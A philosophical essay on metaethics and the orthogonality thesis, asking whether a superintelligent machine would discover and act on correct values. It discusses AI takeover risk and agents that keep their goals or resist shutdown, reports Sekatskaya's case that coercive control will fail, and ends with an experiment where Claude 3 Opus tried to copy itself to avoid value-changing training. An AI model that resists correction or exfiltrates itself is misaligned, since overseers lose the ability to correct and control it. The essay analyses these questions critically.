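Railton holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would take these facts into account, but Railton denies that his wishes are what make the fluids good for Lonnie. He compares an ideally informed person who judges that a certain radioactive decay has a one-in-five chance of happening. She judges this because the chance is one in five, independently of her judgment.

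Railton therefore draws only a limited connection between what people value and what is valuable. Lonnie's craving doesn't make milk good for him, though what is good for him depends partly on his tastes. The conclusion also concerns only what is good *for Lonnie*. Railton concedes that some people may by nature need repugnant things to flourish. He would rather call those things morally bad than deny that they are good for those people. He judges moral rightness by a different standard, roughly what would be rational from a social point of view that counts everyone's interests equally.

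Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (2009, first published in 1989) gives a more general theory: something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis takes valuing to be desiring to desire, so Ines may crave a cigarette without valuing it if she wishes she had no craving. He also asks who "we" are. If "we" are only the speaker and people like her, the theory leaves open what would be valuable for a Pebblesorter. Smith's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), written for the same symposium, gives a much more ambitious answer, on which an action is right only if every rational creature would desire it after reasoning properly.

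Some recent writers ask whether such theories could extend to machines. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) considers what would follow if AI systems came to have ethical standpoints of their own. Lu argues that many familiar metaethical theories are so centred on humans that they might need substantial revision before they could apply to such systems.

David Enoch has asked why idealised wants should have any authority. We trust someone with a good watch about the time because the watch tracks the time, which doesn't depend on her. If there are no independent values for our wants to track, it is unclear why information should improve them. Railton's account suggests a psychological answer. People who wonder whether something is really good for them usually suspect that they know too little or haven't thought clearly. Learning that they would not want it with full information would make most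 of them more doubtful, though Railton allows that reason may not require this response. Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that it will be hard for an analysis of this kind to achieve all its goals.

### Which idealisation?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had treated a theory like Lewis's as his best guess, but he came to doubt that it could pick out one authoritative set of values. He worries that different ways of idealising a person may give different answers, with nothing to show which is right.

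A fully informed version of a person would have to be far more than a well-read human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. This being can't explain the appeal to the ordinary Carlsmith, who would rather create a world of happy puppies. The enlarged Carlsmith may have discovered something precious, or he may have become a stranger whose tastes should carry no weight. We can't settle this by checking whether the light patterns are really valuable, because on this theory his approval is what makes them valuable.

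A more ordinary case is a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. If reflection includes reading it, an altruist may value egoism on reflection. If reflection includes reading every book, what she ends up valuing may depend on which she reads first.

Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure:

- We could choose one without consulting the person's attitudes, such as giving her all the facts. But the facts don't tell her how to resolve a conflict between two things she values for their own sake. If we also make her calm or empathetic, we are relying on our own view of which traits are good.
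- We could use the procedure she now favours. But she may be torn between several, and it is unclear why her opinions about procedures should overrule her other values. She would also be infallible about which procedure to use.
- We could use the procedure she would favour once idealised. But we would have to know how to idealise her before we could find out. A procedure that approves of itself is no solution, since successful brainwashing could leave people grateful for it.

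Railton had anticipated part of this worry. He observed that we can often say how someone's desires would change if she learned one more fact, and that a large change in belief can be made up of many small ones. If the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, we can extend those predictions to the fully informed person. Railton called that condition a big "if". As the novel shows, people may learn the same things in different orders and end up with different values.

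A defender can also accept some vagueness. Some men are clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many plausible idealised versions of him would devote themselves to eating bricks, so the theory can still imply that doing so would be a mistake. It may not settle whether he should prefer puppies or patterns of light. He concludes that it is best to treat his possible idealised selves as advisers, and that he has to choose which of them to heed. On that view, a fact about what someone would value after reflection doesn't settle what is valuable for her until she decides to give it authority.

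### Street's constructivism

The philosopher Sharon Street also starts from the agent's own standpoint, but she doesn't imagine a superhuman version of the agent. On her constructivist theory, a person has a reason to do something if her judgment that she has that reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons, together with the ordinary facts. Her values therefore settle what reasons she has, though her first opinion about those reasons can be mistaken. For example, a woman who thinks it important to treat her children equally, and then learns that she has been favouring the eldest, has made a mistake by her own standards.

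Street's best-known argument for theories of this kind starts from evolution. Natural selection shaped human values, for example by making parents care about their children. Suppose there are also evaluative truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If selection had nothing to do with those truths, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. If selection favoured ancestors who could detect them, we need to explain why, and parental care has a simpler explanation, which is that parents who looked after their children left more descendants. If value depends on attitudes, no such coincidence needs explaining.

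Enoch replies that survival, or something closely connected with it, is at least somewhat good, so when selection pushed our ancestors to value what helped them survive, it also pushed them towards some evaluative truths. Street objects that this reply assumes an evaluative belief that evolution gave us. Enoch's defenders can answer that people also rely on their senses when they explain why the senses are reliable. Street's argument is a challenge for realists, but it doesn't prove that values depend on attitudes.

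The hardest case for Street is a perfectly coherent sadist, such as an imaginary Caligula who values torturing people above everything else and makes no mistakes by his own standards. Street accepts that, on her theory, he has most reason to torture people. She points out that such a creature would be very unlike any actual human, and that the rest of us would have excellent reasons to stop him. Both points are fair, but neither gives her a way to say that Caligula's values are wrong for him to have.

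### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky tries to let human values determine what "right" refers to without letting rightness change whenever those values change. He asks what would follow if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people.

Yudkowsky thinks "right" is a function with one input, an action, and a built-in standard for judging it. The standard includes whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. On this view, Right(killing) stays false after Yudkowsky takes the pill, even if he then kills someone. If "right" instead took a person as a second input and depended on that person's values, Right(killing, Yudkowsky) would be false before the pill and might be true afterwards.

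He compares this to arithmetic, using imaginary people whose brains automatically perceive the remainder when the number of objects in a group is divided by five. To them, 17 objects look the same in this respect as 2 objects. They would be wrong to think the remainder was a further physical property, like electric charge. But it is true that 17 leaves a remainder of 2, and someone who perceived 3 would be mistaken. Yudkowsky thinks moral judgments can be true or false in a similar way.

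Nobody can write out the full standard, and Yudkowsky includes in it the arguments that would persuade the speaker if she heard them. Her present moral opinions only approximate the standard, so they can be wrong. Critics say that this is the wrong kind of moral error. If "right" refers to the standard that her deepest values pick out, she can know without any investigation that those values are right. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that people can be badly mistaken about what their deepest values are. That is true, but the critics also want it to be possible for someone to identify her deepest values correctly and for those values to be wrong.

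Critics also say that Yudkowsky's view amounts to relativism. On his account, the human word "right" refers to one standard, and the Pebblesorters' nearest equivalent refers to another, which concerns prime numbers. When a human calls saving a child "right" and a Pebblesorter applies its own word to a heap of 103 pebbles, both speak truly and they aren't disagreeing. A relativist would describe this in much the same way.

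Yudkowsky rejects the label "relativist". He says a relativist would hold that eating babies would be right if we wanted to eat them, and he denies that. He justifies saving a child by the fact that the child will live and be happy, which isn't a fact about human preferences. Human evolution explains why he cares about children, but it isn't his justification for saving them.

This answers the objection that rightness varies with what people happen to want, but not the objection that the standard itself has no special authority. A Pebblesorter could likewise say that a heap of 103 pebbles is correct because 103 is prime, not because Pebblesorters like primes. Yudkowsky accepts that no argument would move every possible mind, and he thinks we shouldn't want one.

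The account also risks turning real moral disagreements into misunderstandings. If Owen Wingrave and his relatives had different deepest values, then "Owen ought to enlist" would mean something different when they said it than when he did. Yet they seem to disagree about the same question. Yudkowsky responds that humans probably have enough in common that most of their disagreements are real, and are about what they would all conclude if they knew the facts and had a million years to think. This may be true, but it depends on human psychology, and he admits that it might not hold for psychopaths.

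### Theories that reject the bridge premise

Robust realists such as Enoch and Derek Parfit think that some things are worth valuing whatever anyone's attitudes are, and that these facts are not natural facts. Parfit argued against basing reasons on desires by imagining a man who, even after informed reflection, has no desire to avoid a period of future agony. If all his reasons came from his desires, he might have no reason to avoid it, but Parfit thought he obviously has one. Some defenders of desire-based theories doubt that a man could understand what agony is like and remain indifferent to it. Others, including Street, accept that such a man might have no reason to avoid the agony and deny that this refutes their view.

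Enoch also argues from how people should handle conflicts. If two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one prefers a film and the other tennis, neither should insist on her preference merely because it is hers. They should compromise or toss a coin. But if one of them wants to do something cruel, the other shouldn't offer to toss a coin. Enoch thinks theories that base morality on preferences have trouble explaining this difference. A subjectivist can reply that people may have a strong preference against compromising over cruelty, but the friend who wants to be cruel may have an equally strong preference the other way.

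Mackie thought that objective values would be too strange to exist. As Moberger explains, they would be requirements that simply existed, without coming from any person or even from God. Mackie compared an objective demand for payment to an invisible hook that reaches out and fishes for the money. He also thought that moral disagreement is easier to explain if people's moral views reflect their ways of life than if those views are perceptions of objective values. On the usual reading, he concluded that nothing is morally right or wrong, because ordinary moral claims assume that objective values exist.

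That reading may be mistaken. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, counts 46 places where Mackie denies that there are objective values and 14 where he denies that there are objective moral values, but none where he denies that there are moral values. Berker argues that Mackie believed in moral values and thought that they depended on people's desires, choices and other concerns. He also considers the objection that Mackie may have avoided saying "there are no moral values" because "values" is ambiguous and the sentence might be read as denying that people value things morally. Berker replies that Mackie also never denies that there are moral obligations, and "obligation" doesn't have this ambiguity.

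If Berker is right, Mackie rejected the inference from valuing to objective value but could have accepted one from people's concerns to moral value. That would also make it less puzzling that he spent the later chapters of his book arguing about which actions are right.

Expressivists, the most influential non-cognitivists today, think that people who call murder wrong express an attitude or a plan rather than describe one. On this view, to accept that "whatever A values is worth valuing" is to endorse whatever A values, including B's death, and not to discover what value consists in. An expressivist can also say that murder would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, because she opposes murder in that situation too.

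The main difficulty for expressivists is explaining why moral sentences behave so much like descriptions. People use them in arguments, put them after "if", and call them true. Railton (1992), in *Nonfactualism about normative discourse*, points out that a theory like Allan Gibbard's needs an unusual account of meaning that imitates the ordinary one. Railton also notes that terms such as "good" and "reason for action" appear in explanations as well as evaluations, which makes it hard to separate fact from value word by word.

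We can't tell which of these views someone holds by asking whether the Nazis were bad. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord observes in *The Many Moral Realisms* (1986) that realists and anti-realists alike can say the Nazis were bad, and even that they were *really* bad.

### Natural facts that aren't about the agent's values

Naturalist realists think that moral facts are natural facts, which people can investigate much as they investigate other facts about the world. These needn't be facts about what people value, since most natural facts have nothing to do with anyone's values. If wrongness consists in causing needless suffering, for example, then whether caning is wrong depends on what it does to children. A father's approval of caning is also a natural fact, but it wouldn't make caning right.

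Railton argues that valuing something is different from measuring things by a standard one recognises as genuine. His example is Hume's sensible knave, who cheats whenever he gains by it. If justice is whatever serves the general welfare, the knave can see that his cheating is unjust, and he can use the difference between just and unjust people to plan his next fraud. He can still ask, "But what is that to me?", because he recognises the standard of justice but doesn't value justice.

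People's desires may still be relevant, because the general welfare may consist partly in people getting what they want. The knave's desires would then count alongside everyone else's, but his wanting a diamond wouldn't make it right to steal one. Some philosophers will object that a moral fact should give everyone a reason to act, including the knave. Railton accepts that the knave may have no such reason. He thinks moral requirements can apply to a rational person who has no reason to obey them.

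The table compares all these positions.

| View | What makes "X is worth valuing" true | Whom the answer applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivism | The speaker values X. | The speaker |
| Harman's relativism | An implicit agreement supports X. | People who share the agreement |
| Railton on a person's good | Facts about the person and her situation would lead her informed self to want her to seek X. | That person |
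| Lewis | We would value X under ideal conditions. | Whoever "we" are |
| Street's constructivism | Valuing X withstands scrutiny from the agent's other values. | That agent |
| Yudkowsky | X meets the standard that the human word "right" picks out. | Everyone, but by a human standard |
| Smith | All rational creatures would desire X if they reasoned properly. | All rational creatures |
| Naturalist realism | X has the natural property that being valuable consists in. | Everyone |
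| Robust realism | X is worth valuing, and no fact about attitudes or nature makes it so. | Everyone |
| Mackie, on the usual reading | Nothing does. | Nobody |
| Expressivism | The sentence expresses an attitude, and calling it true expresses the attitude again. | Everyone the attitude covers |

If Street's theory is true, we can validly infer from the paperclip agent's coherent values that paperclips are valuable for that agent, and likewise that warmth is valuable for the agent that cares only about keeping people warm. These conclusions don't conflict, and neither implies that paperclips or warmth would be worth valuing if no agent valued them. Conclusions about what is good for Lonnie or what a group's agreement supports are limited in the same way. The bridge premise makes the inference valid by adding "for this agent" or "for this group" to the conclusion, and anyone who drops those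 words repeats the original mistake.

Yudkowsky's theory is harder to classify. It resembles normative objectivity in that a human who accepts it can say that saving children would be right even if nobody valued it. But the Pebblesorter can say the same about prime heaps in his own language, and the theory provides no further standard for deciding between them.

### Would universal agreement be enough?

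The words "for this agent" would matter much less if all agents had the same values after ideal reflection. If they all valued the relief of suffering, for example, then relieving suffering would be valuable for all of them. Whether greater intelligence would make agents' values more similar is a separate question. Even if all idealised agents had the same values, philosophers would disagree about whether that made value stance-independent.

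Smith wants to explain the difference between disapproving of people and merely disliking them. Someone who loves Leningrad (now St Petersburg) may find it odd that a Berliner would rather live in Berlin, but the Berliner isn't making a mistake. Smith thinks that someone who doesn't care about justice is making one. He argues that this can be true only if reason requires moral concern.

He suggests that such a requirement might be that if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, then doing it is desirable, other things being equal. If this principle is valid, a person who knows that she could relieve someone's pain but doesn't think it at all desirable to do so is reasoning badly, like someone who believes "if it is raining, the match is off" and "it is raining" but not "the match is off".

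Smith doesn't claim to have proved that any such principle is valid. If none is, he says, claims that an action is right are strictly speaking false, unless we revise our idea of rightness, perhaps in a relativist direction. Simon Blackburn, an expressivist, thinks that philosophers who hope to prove nasty people unreasonable are chasing a "holy grail", because moral motivation depends on desires that we have to take for granted. Smith replies that our confidence in arithmetic also rests on dispositions we take for granted, and we don't conclude that arithmetic is arbitrary. The comparison helps Smith only if the disposition to care about other people's pain is part of reasoning in the way that the disposition to add correctly is, which Blackburn would deny.

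Suppose, though, that all idealised agents did agree. There could be several explanations, and they would have different consequences:

- The agents might all have recognised something that was true independently of them. Parfit hoped for agreement of this kind and thought that deep disagreement under ideal conditions would count against his view. In this case, the agreement would be evidence of stance-independent value but wouldn't create it.
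- The agents might have similar histories. If all of them evolved in cooperative groups, they might all value fairness, but their agreement would show no more about what is worth valuing than a shared taste for sugar does.
- Reasoning itself might lead every possible rational agent to the same desires, as Smith proposes. No such agent could then disagree without making a mistake.

Philosophers disagree most about how to classify the last case. Those who would call it realism can point out that what is right wouldn't depend on the actual attitudes of any person, society or species. If everyone came to approve of torture, they would all be reasoning badly, and torture would still be wrong. Smith's theory therefore passes the usual test for stance-independence.

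Russ Shafer-Landau, a moral realist, applies a stricter test, which requires that moral standards not owe their truth to approval from any perspective, even a hypothetical one. Smith's theory fails this test if torture is wrong *because* ideally rational agents would oppose it. We can't determine whether that is why torture is wrong by asking if it would still be wrong were those agents to approve of it, because on Smith's theory they couldn't approve of it. Philosophers can agree about what every ideal agent would desire and which acts are right or wrong, and still disagree about whether the agents' desires explain the values or the reverse.

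## What the orthogonality thesis does and does not say about correct values

The orthogonality thesis is the best-known reason not to count on a clever enough machine to work out what is right and then do it. Some people who think about AI hope that this would happen. If it did, greater intelligence would make agents' values more alike, and builders could worry less about which goals they gave their machines.

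The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which claims that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. An agent far more intelligent than any person could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or only to calculate more digits of pi.

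Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The paperclip agent uses this skill when it works out that the unreliable machine will make more paperclips on average than the reliable one.

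The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals are worth having. It implies that an intelligent machine could have the goal of counting sand or the goal of relieving suffering, but this doesn't show that one goal is better than the other, or that neither is. Someone who thinks that counting sand is a terrible waste of a powerful mind can accept the thesis, and so can an error theorist.

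Bostrom also doesn't think the thesis depends on Hume's theory of motivation. Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a machine could believe every moral truth and still not care. But even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might even work so differently from people that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

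Bostrom takes an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be a brilliant planner, able to schedule all his operations efficiently for Tuesdays.

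With "intelligence" defined this way, the thesis is hard to deny, and some of its defenders say it was meant to be obvious. It is still worth stating because many people assume the opposite. In a draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong describes his target as the instinctive thought that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality and everything would be fine. He wanted to make people who think this give arguments for it.

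### Possible machines and likely machines

The published paper, Armstrong (2013), defends a narrower version of the thesis. Armstrong argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, starting with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but its definition works with any reward function. Armstrong then argues that if people can build machines as intelligent as themselves, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals.

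*Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, distinguishes a basic form of the thesis from a strong one. In the basic form, arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that no goal makes an intelligent agent harder to create, except to the extent that it is hard to compute how to achieve that goal. In Arbital's example, an alien offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same calculations.

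This is good evidence that skill at making paperclips doesn't depend on why someone wants them. It is weaker evidence that a mind could keep wanting paperclips for their own sake however much it learned, because the people in the example really want the money.

Neither form implies anything about which machines people are likely to build. If engineers built a thousand superintelligent machines, of which 999 cared about people and one cared only about sand, the thesis would be true. It would also be true if the numbers were reversed. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people use the claim about possibility to support the much stronger claim that hostile AI is likely. It attributes this partly to the word "orthogonal", which many readers take to mean "uncorrelated", and finds a similar ambiguity in Armstrong's paper.

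The complaint has some merit, because developers don't pick goals at random from all the goals a machine could have. Bostrom himself thinks we may be able to predict a machine's goals from its designers' intentions if they are competent, or from the person whose brain they copied if they built it that way. But he also points out that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without being easy to produce. This is true of machines that respect human beings as well as machines that count grains of sand.

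### From moral realism to a well-behaved machine

Anyone who expects moral truth to keep a superintelligent machine in line needs three premises:

- Some values are correct.
- A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover which values are correct.
- Discovering this would move the agent to act on them.

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he labels the premises realism, cognitivism and internalism. "Cognitivism" normally means only that moral judgments can be true or false, but his premise also requires that any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which are true.

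Correct values could exist even if intelligence were not enough to find them. Suppose Sharon Rawlette is right and the badness of agony lies in how it feels. A machine that felt nothing might know everything about nerves and screaming without learning what was bad about being burned. It might take people's word that being burned is bad, but people also tell it many contradictory things about value.

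The third premise raises an old dispute about moral motivation. Motivational internalists think that a moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation with it. On their view, if a woman sincerely judges that she ought to visit her sick uncle, she must be at least slightly inclined to go. Motivational externalists think that she could make the judgment and feel no inclination at all, and that she will go only if she also cares about something else, such as doing the right thing, her uncle's happiness or inheriting his money. In Owen Wingrave's case, internalists and externalists would disagree about whether believing that he ought to enlist would have to motivate him, whereas the earlier dispute was about whether he had a reason to enlist.

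If externalism is true, a machine could learn that killing is wrong the way it learns the boiling point of mercury. It would then use that fact when doing so served its goals, as Railton's knave uses his knowledge of justice to plan frauds.

Internalism helps, but most versions guarantee only *some* motivation. For the paperclip agent, making paperclips with the unreliable machine has an expected value of 60. If the agent comes to believe it ought to heat the shelter instead, and this belief gives it a motive worth 20, it will still make paperclips. It would heat the shelter only if the motive were worth more than 60, and internalism alone doesn't guarantee that.

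Internalism can also make the second premise harder to defend. If a machine calmly reported that killing people was wrong while it was killing them, many internalists would say that it hadn't made a moral judgment and was only repeating what people call wrong. On that view, discovering moral truth takes more than stating true moral sentences, and a superb planner might never do it. Bostrom allows for this when he suggests that a machine could plan perfectly and still lack a faculty it would need to fully comprehend moral facts.

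*The domain of orthogonality*, a reply to Bostrom, argues that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they rule out a large part of his graph of possible agents. That follows only if every agent in that part would grasp those truths and the resulting motive would outweigh the agent's other motives.

Even if all three premises were true, the machine might not be good for us. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which the correct morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A machine that acted on it might convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are not very efficient at this, so it would convert us too. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine gets the other hundred billion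 or so galaxies, but a machine fully moved by this morality would have no obvious reason to accept it.

### Three mistaken inferences

The three premises help to show what is wrong with some common arguments.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that no values are correct. A perfectly intelligent machine that devoted itself to paperclips might have failed to discover the correct values, or it might have discovered them and not cared. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, come close to suggesting otherwise when they summarise Bostrom's view. They quote him on machines that count sand or make paperclips, and then add that "any goal is as good as any other". Bostrom doesn't claim this. He says the thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts that motivate everyone who fully comprehends them.

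The argument that orthogonality fails because some values are correct uses only the first premise. It skips the other two, that an intelligent agent would recognize the correct values and that it would then act on them. Whether smoking shortens people's lives has a correct answer, but some smokers don't know it, and Ines knows it and smokes anyway. Agents may be more likely to recognize and act on moral truths than medical ones, but that claim needs an argument.

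A machine's goals can be criticised even when there is no doubt about what they are. Suppose engineers establish that a machine cares only about paperclips. A critic who says that five people's warmth matters more than sixty paperclips isn't disputing that descriptive fact. If the third premise is false, the criticism may well not change the machine's mind. But it can be correct without persuading the machine, and it could still be useful, because the engineers might listen to it and may be able to switch the machine off.

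### Would a very capable machine discover what is worth pursuing?

One moral realist argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that a superintelligent machine would recognise moral truths. If Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, were fully rational, he would realise that pain is just as bad on a Tuesday. Similarly, a machine millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. General intelligence usually extends across subjects, so the machine wouldn't be good only at planning. To take over the world, it would have to know calculus, and it would surely know that there can't be married bachelors. If it could grasp abstract truths like these, the realist argued, it should be able to grasp moral ones too. People evolved to reproduce, and their ability to reason has let them question that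 aim.

These are real arguments for the second premise, but the comparison with mathematics has a weakness. A machine built to make paperclips would make fewer of them if it got its calculus wrong, so its goal gives it a reason to correct the error. If it were wrong about the worth of paperclips, it wouldn't make fewer and might make more. It also wouldn't have to contradict itself, as it would if it believed in married bachelors.

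A philosopher who replied to the essay argued that reasoning tends to make a set of beliefs more coherent, but that there may be many perfectly coherent sets of values, and an agent with the wrong starting point may reason its way to the wrong one. The essay's writer answered that reasoning can also give us new insights that don't come from making our existing beliefs more coherent. This may be true of people, but the dispute is about whether it would be true of any sufficiently capable machine.

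Parfit's example doesn't settle it either. His man knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt just as much, that he will be the one who feels it, and that the days of the week are an arbitrary convention, but he has the strange preference anyway. We can say that he isn't fully rational, but if full rationality includes having the right preferences, we can't assume that a machine would be fully rational just because it was extremely capable.

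The writer is about 85% confident in moral realism and close to 50% confident that the orthogonality thesis is false. If the thesis is false only when all three premises hold, then, given realism, the other two premises must have about a 59% chance of both being true (0.5 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.59). If those two are independent and equally likely, each must have a probability of about 77%, which seems high for claims that philosophers have disputed for so long.

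The writer also suggests that we should perhaps ignore the possibility that realism is false, because in that case nothing matters and it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. But if realism were false, ignoring that possibility wouldn't make the machine any safer. The writer also assumes that things can matter only if realism is true, which Street and most other anti-realists deny.

The essay mostly doesn't dispute Bostrom's claim. It asks whether a brilliant machine that people actually built would see that some things aren't worth doing, rather than whether we can imagine one that maximises paperclips. That is a question about likelihood, and it is reasonable to be unsure of the answer.

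Müller and Cannon approach the second premise by examining what "intelligence" means in a standard argument about the risk from AI. The argument's premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Its conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. They think the argument uses the word in two senses, because the claim about losing control concerns *general* intelligence, which exceeds human ability in virtually every domain, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only *instrumental* intelligence. They accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence. But people can reflect on their goals and revise them on ethical grounds, so Müller and Cannon would expect a machine with greater general intelligence to be able to do so too.

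Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to suppose that it could think about banks but not about what matters more than winning.

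Häggström replies that the machine could consider whether killing all humans has "negative utility", just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. A more intelligent machine would be less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. Whether the machine would accept the claim about killing humans likewise depends on whether the claim is true, and so on what "negative utility" means. If it means that the machine would win fewer games, the claim is false whenever the number of wins stays the same. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine could agree and go on playing Go.

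This reply also shows that the line isn't arbitrary. The machine thinks about banks and power supplies because they affect how many games it wins, while the question of whether winning matters does not. But a realist will say that Häggström has left out a third meaning, on which killing everyone is simply bad. Häggström accepts that this could change matters, so he goes on to discuss the three premises.

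Müller and Cannon are right that the two senses of intelligence differ, and that nobody can move from one to the other without further argument. But the argument about human survival may not need general intelligence in their sense. A machine that was very good at planning, persuasion and engineering could be very hard to control, even if it was poor at moral philosophy. If it was good at moral philosophy too, it would still have to care about its conclusions to act on them. People sometimes revise their goals for the better and sometimes for the worse, so their example shows that improvement is possible, but not that it happens to every intelligent agent.

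### Would the discovery change what the machine does?

The paperclip agent would usually be making a mistake by its own values if it stopped caring about paperclips, and Bostrom thinks agents in general have the same kind of reason to keep their final goals. Häggström adds that reflection wouldn't change this. If a paperclip machine considers whether to care about preserving ecosystems instead, it can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will usually keep the goal it has.

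There are exceptions. Suppose a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip machine adopts the new goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip machine will change its goal because that is how to get the most paperclips, not because it has discovered that ecosystems are worth more.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximising machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more by some deeper measure. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never really have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only of making them until it found something worthier. He later recognised that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal that moral discoveries don't affect, which someone who accepts all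 three premises denies.

Armstrong suggested to Häggström that there are positions in between. We can think of a machine's goals as moving along a path while it reflects. If orthogonality holds, such paths can end almost anywhere, and if all three premises hold, they all end at the correct values. But there might instead be a handful of possible endpoints, some much better than others. Designers would then have less freedom to choose a machine's goals, and would need to give it initial goals that led to a good endpoint.

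Müller and Cannon briefly consider a machine that sees that its goals are wrong but has no motivation to change them. They doubt that this rescues the argument about human survival, partly because they wonder whether a machine without motivation would be dangerous. But a machine can lack *moral* motivation and still be highly motivated in other ways, as the paperclip agent is.

Sekatskaya (2026) is more hopeful in *Against Coercion*. She thinks attempts to control advanced AI by force will fail, and considers whether machines might come to share our values naturally. She thinks there is "a decent chance" that humans and machines will agree on moral truths if those truths are like mathematical ones. She claims no more than that, because it is an open question what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them.

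She says that moral laws differ from physical laws because an agent can recognise a moral law and still break it, which is why it makes sense to blame people. But she also says that if realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it *will* align with the objective values, whatever its designers want. This doesn't follow from anything she has said about moral laws, and her point that agents can knowingly break them counts against it. She could define a genuine moral agent as one that does what is right, but then we would need a reason to think that a superintelligent machine would be one.

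Sekatskaya also suggests that intelligent social beings might all adopt certain norms because they have to cooperate, just as sharks and dolphins separately evolved similar shapes because both have to swim. For example, a species whose members freely killed their own group would probably die out. This argument could be right even if moral realism is false and no values are correct, because it is about which values agents will come to have. It applies only while the agents need each other, though, and Sekatskaya asks why a machine that no longer needed people wouldn't delete its moral sense.

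She answers with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill", which would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. People who care about babies would refuse the pill, even for a reward. A machine that truly identified with humane values might refuse to delete those values for the same reason. She adds that this will work only if people stop coercing such machines and give them rights.

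The thought experiment is convincing about a machine that already cares about people, but a paperclip machine would turn down a "Compassion Pill" just as firmly. Agents that protect their values will protect bad ones too, so the outcome depends on the values the machine has when it becomes able to choose whether to change them.

### Values learned along with everything else

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the separation of intelligence from values without relying on any of the three premises. He argues that the world contains too many possibilities for any agent to check them all against its goal. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns would have to consider 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. An intelligent agent has to ignore nearly all its options, and Heylighen thinks it needs values to pick out the relevant ones. In living things,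 knowledge and values evolved together for this reason.

He thinks language models solve the problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible. They absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge. A language model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible won't suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these systems.

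If Heylighen is right, people who build AI by training it on human writing are less likely to end up with a paperclip maximiser. That would be very good news, but it is again a claim about likelihood. He also argues that a machine devoted to a single goal could never be intelligent enough to threaten us, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. That would challenge the thesis itself, at least for machines that could physically exist. But chess programs already beat every human player without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. They ignore most moves because those moves are unlikely to help them win. An agent needs some way of telling what is relevant to its goal, but that needn't include human moral values.

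Heylighen could reply that chess is a very limited domain, and that a machine can become competent in the real world only by learning from people. But a machine could learn what people value without valuing it, as a confidence trickster does. Training on human writing also doesn't reliably make a model accept human control. Sekatskaya cites an experiment in which the language model Claude 3 Opus, faced with training that would change its values, tried to copy itself elsewhere between 35% and 80% of the time in one set-up.

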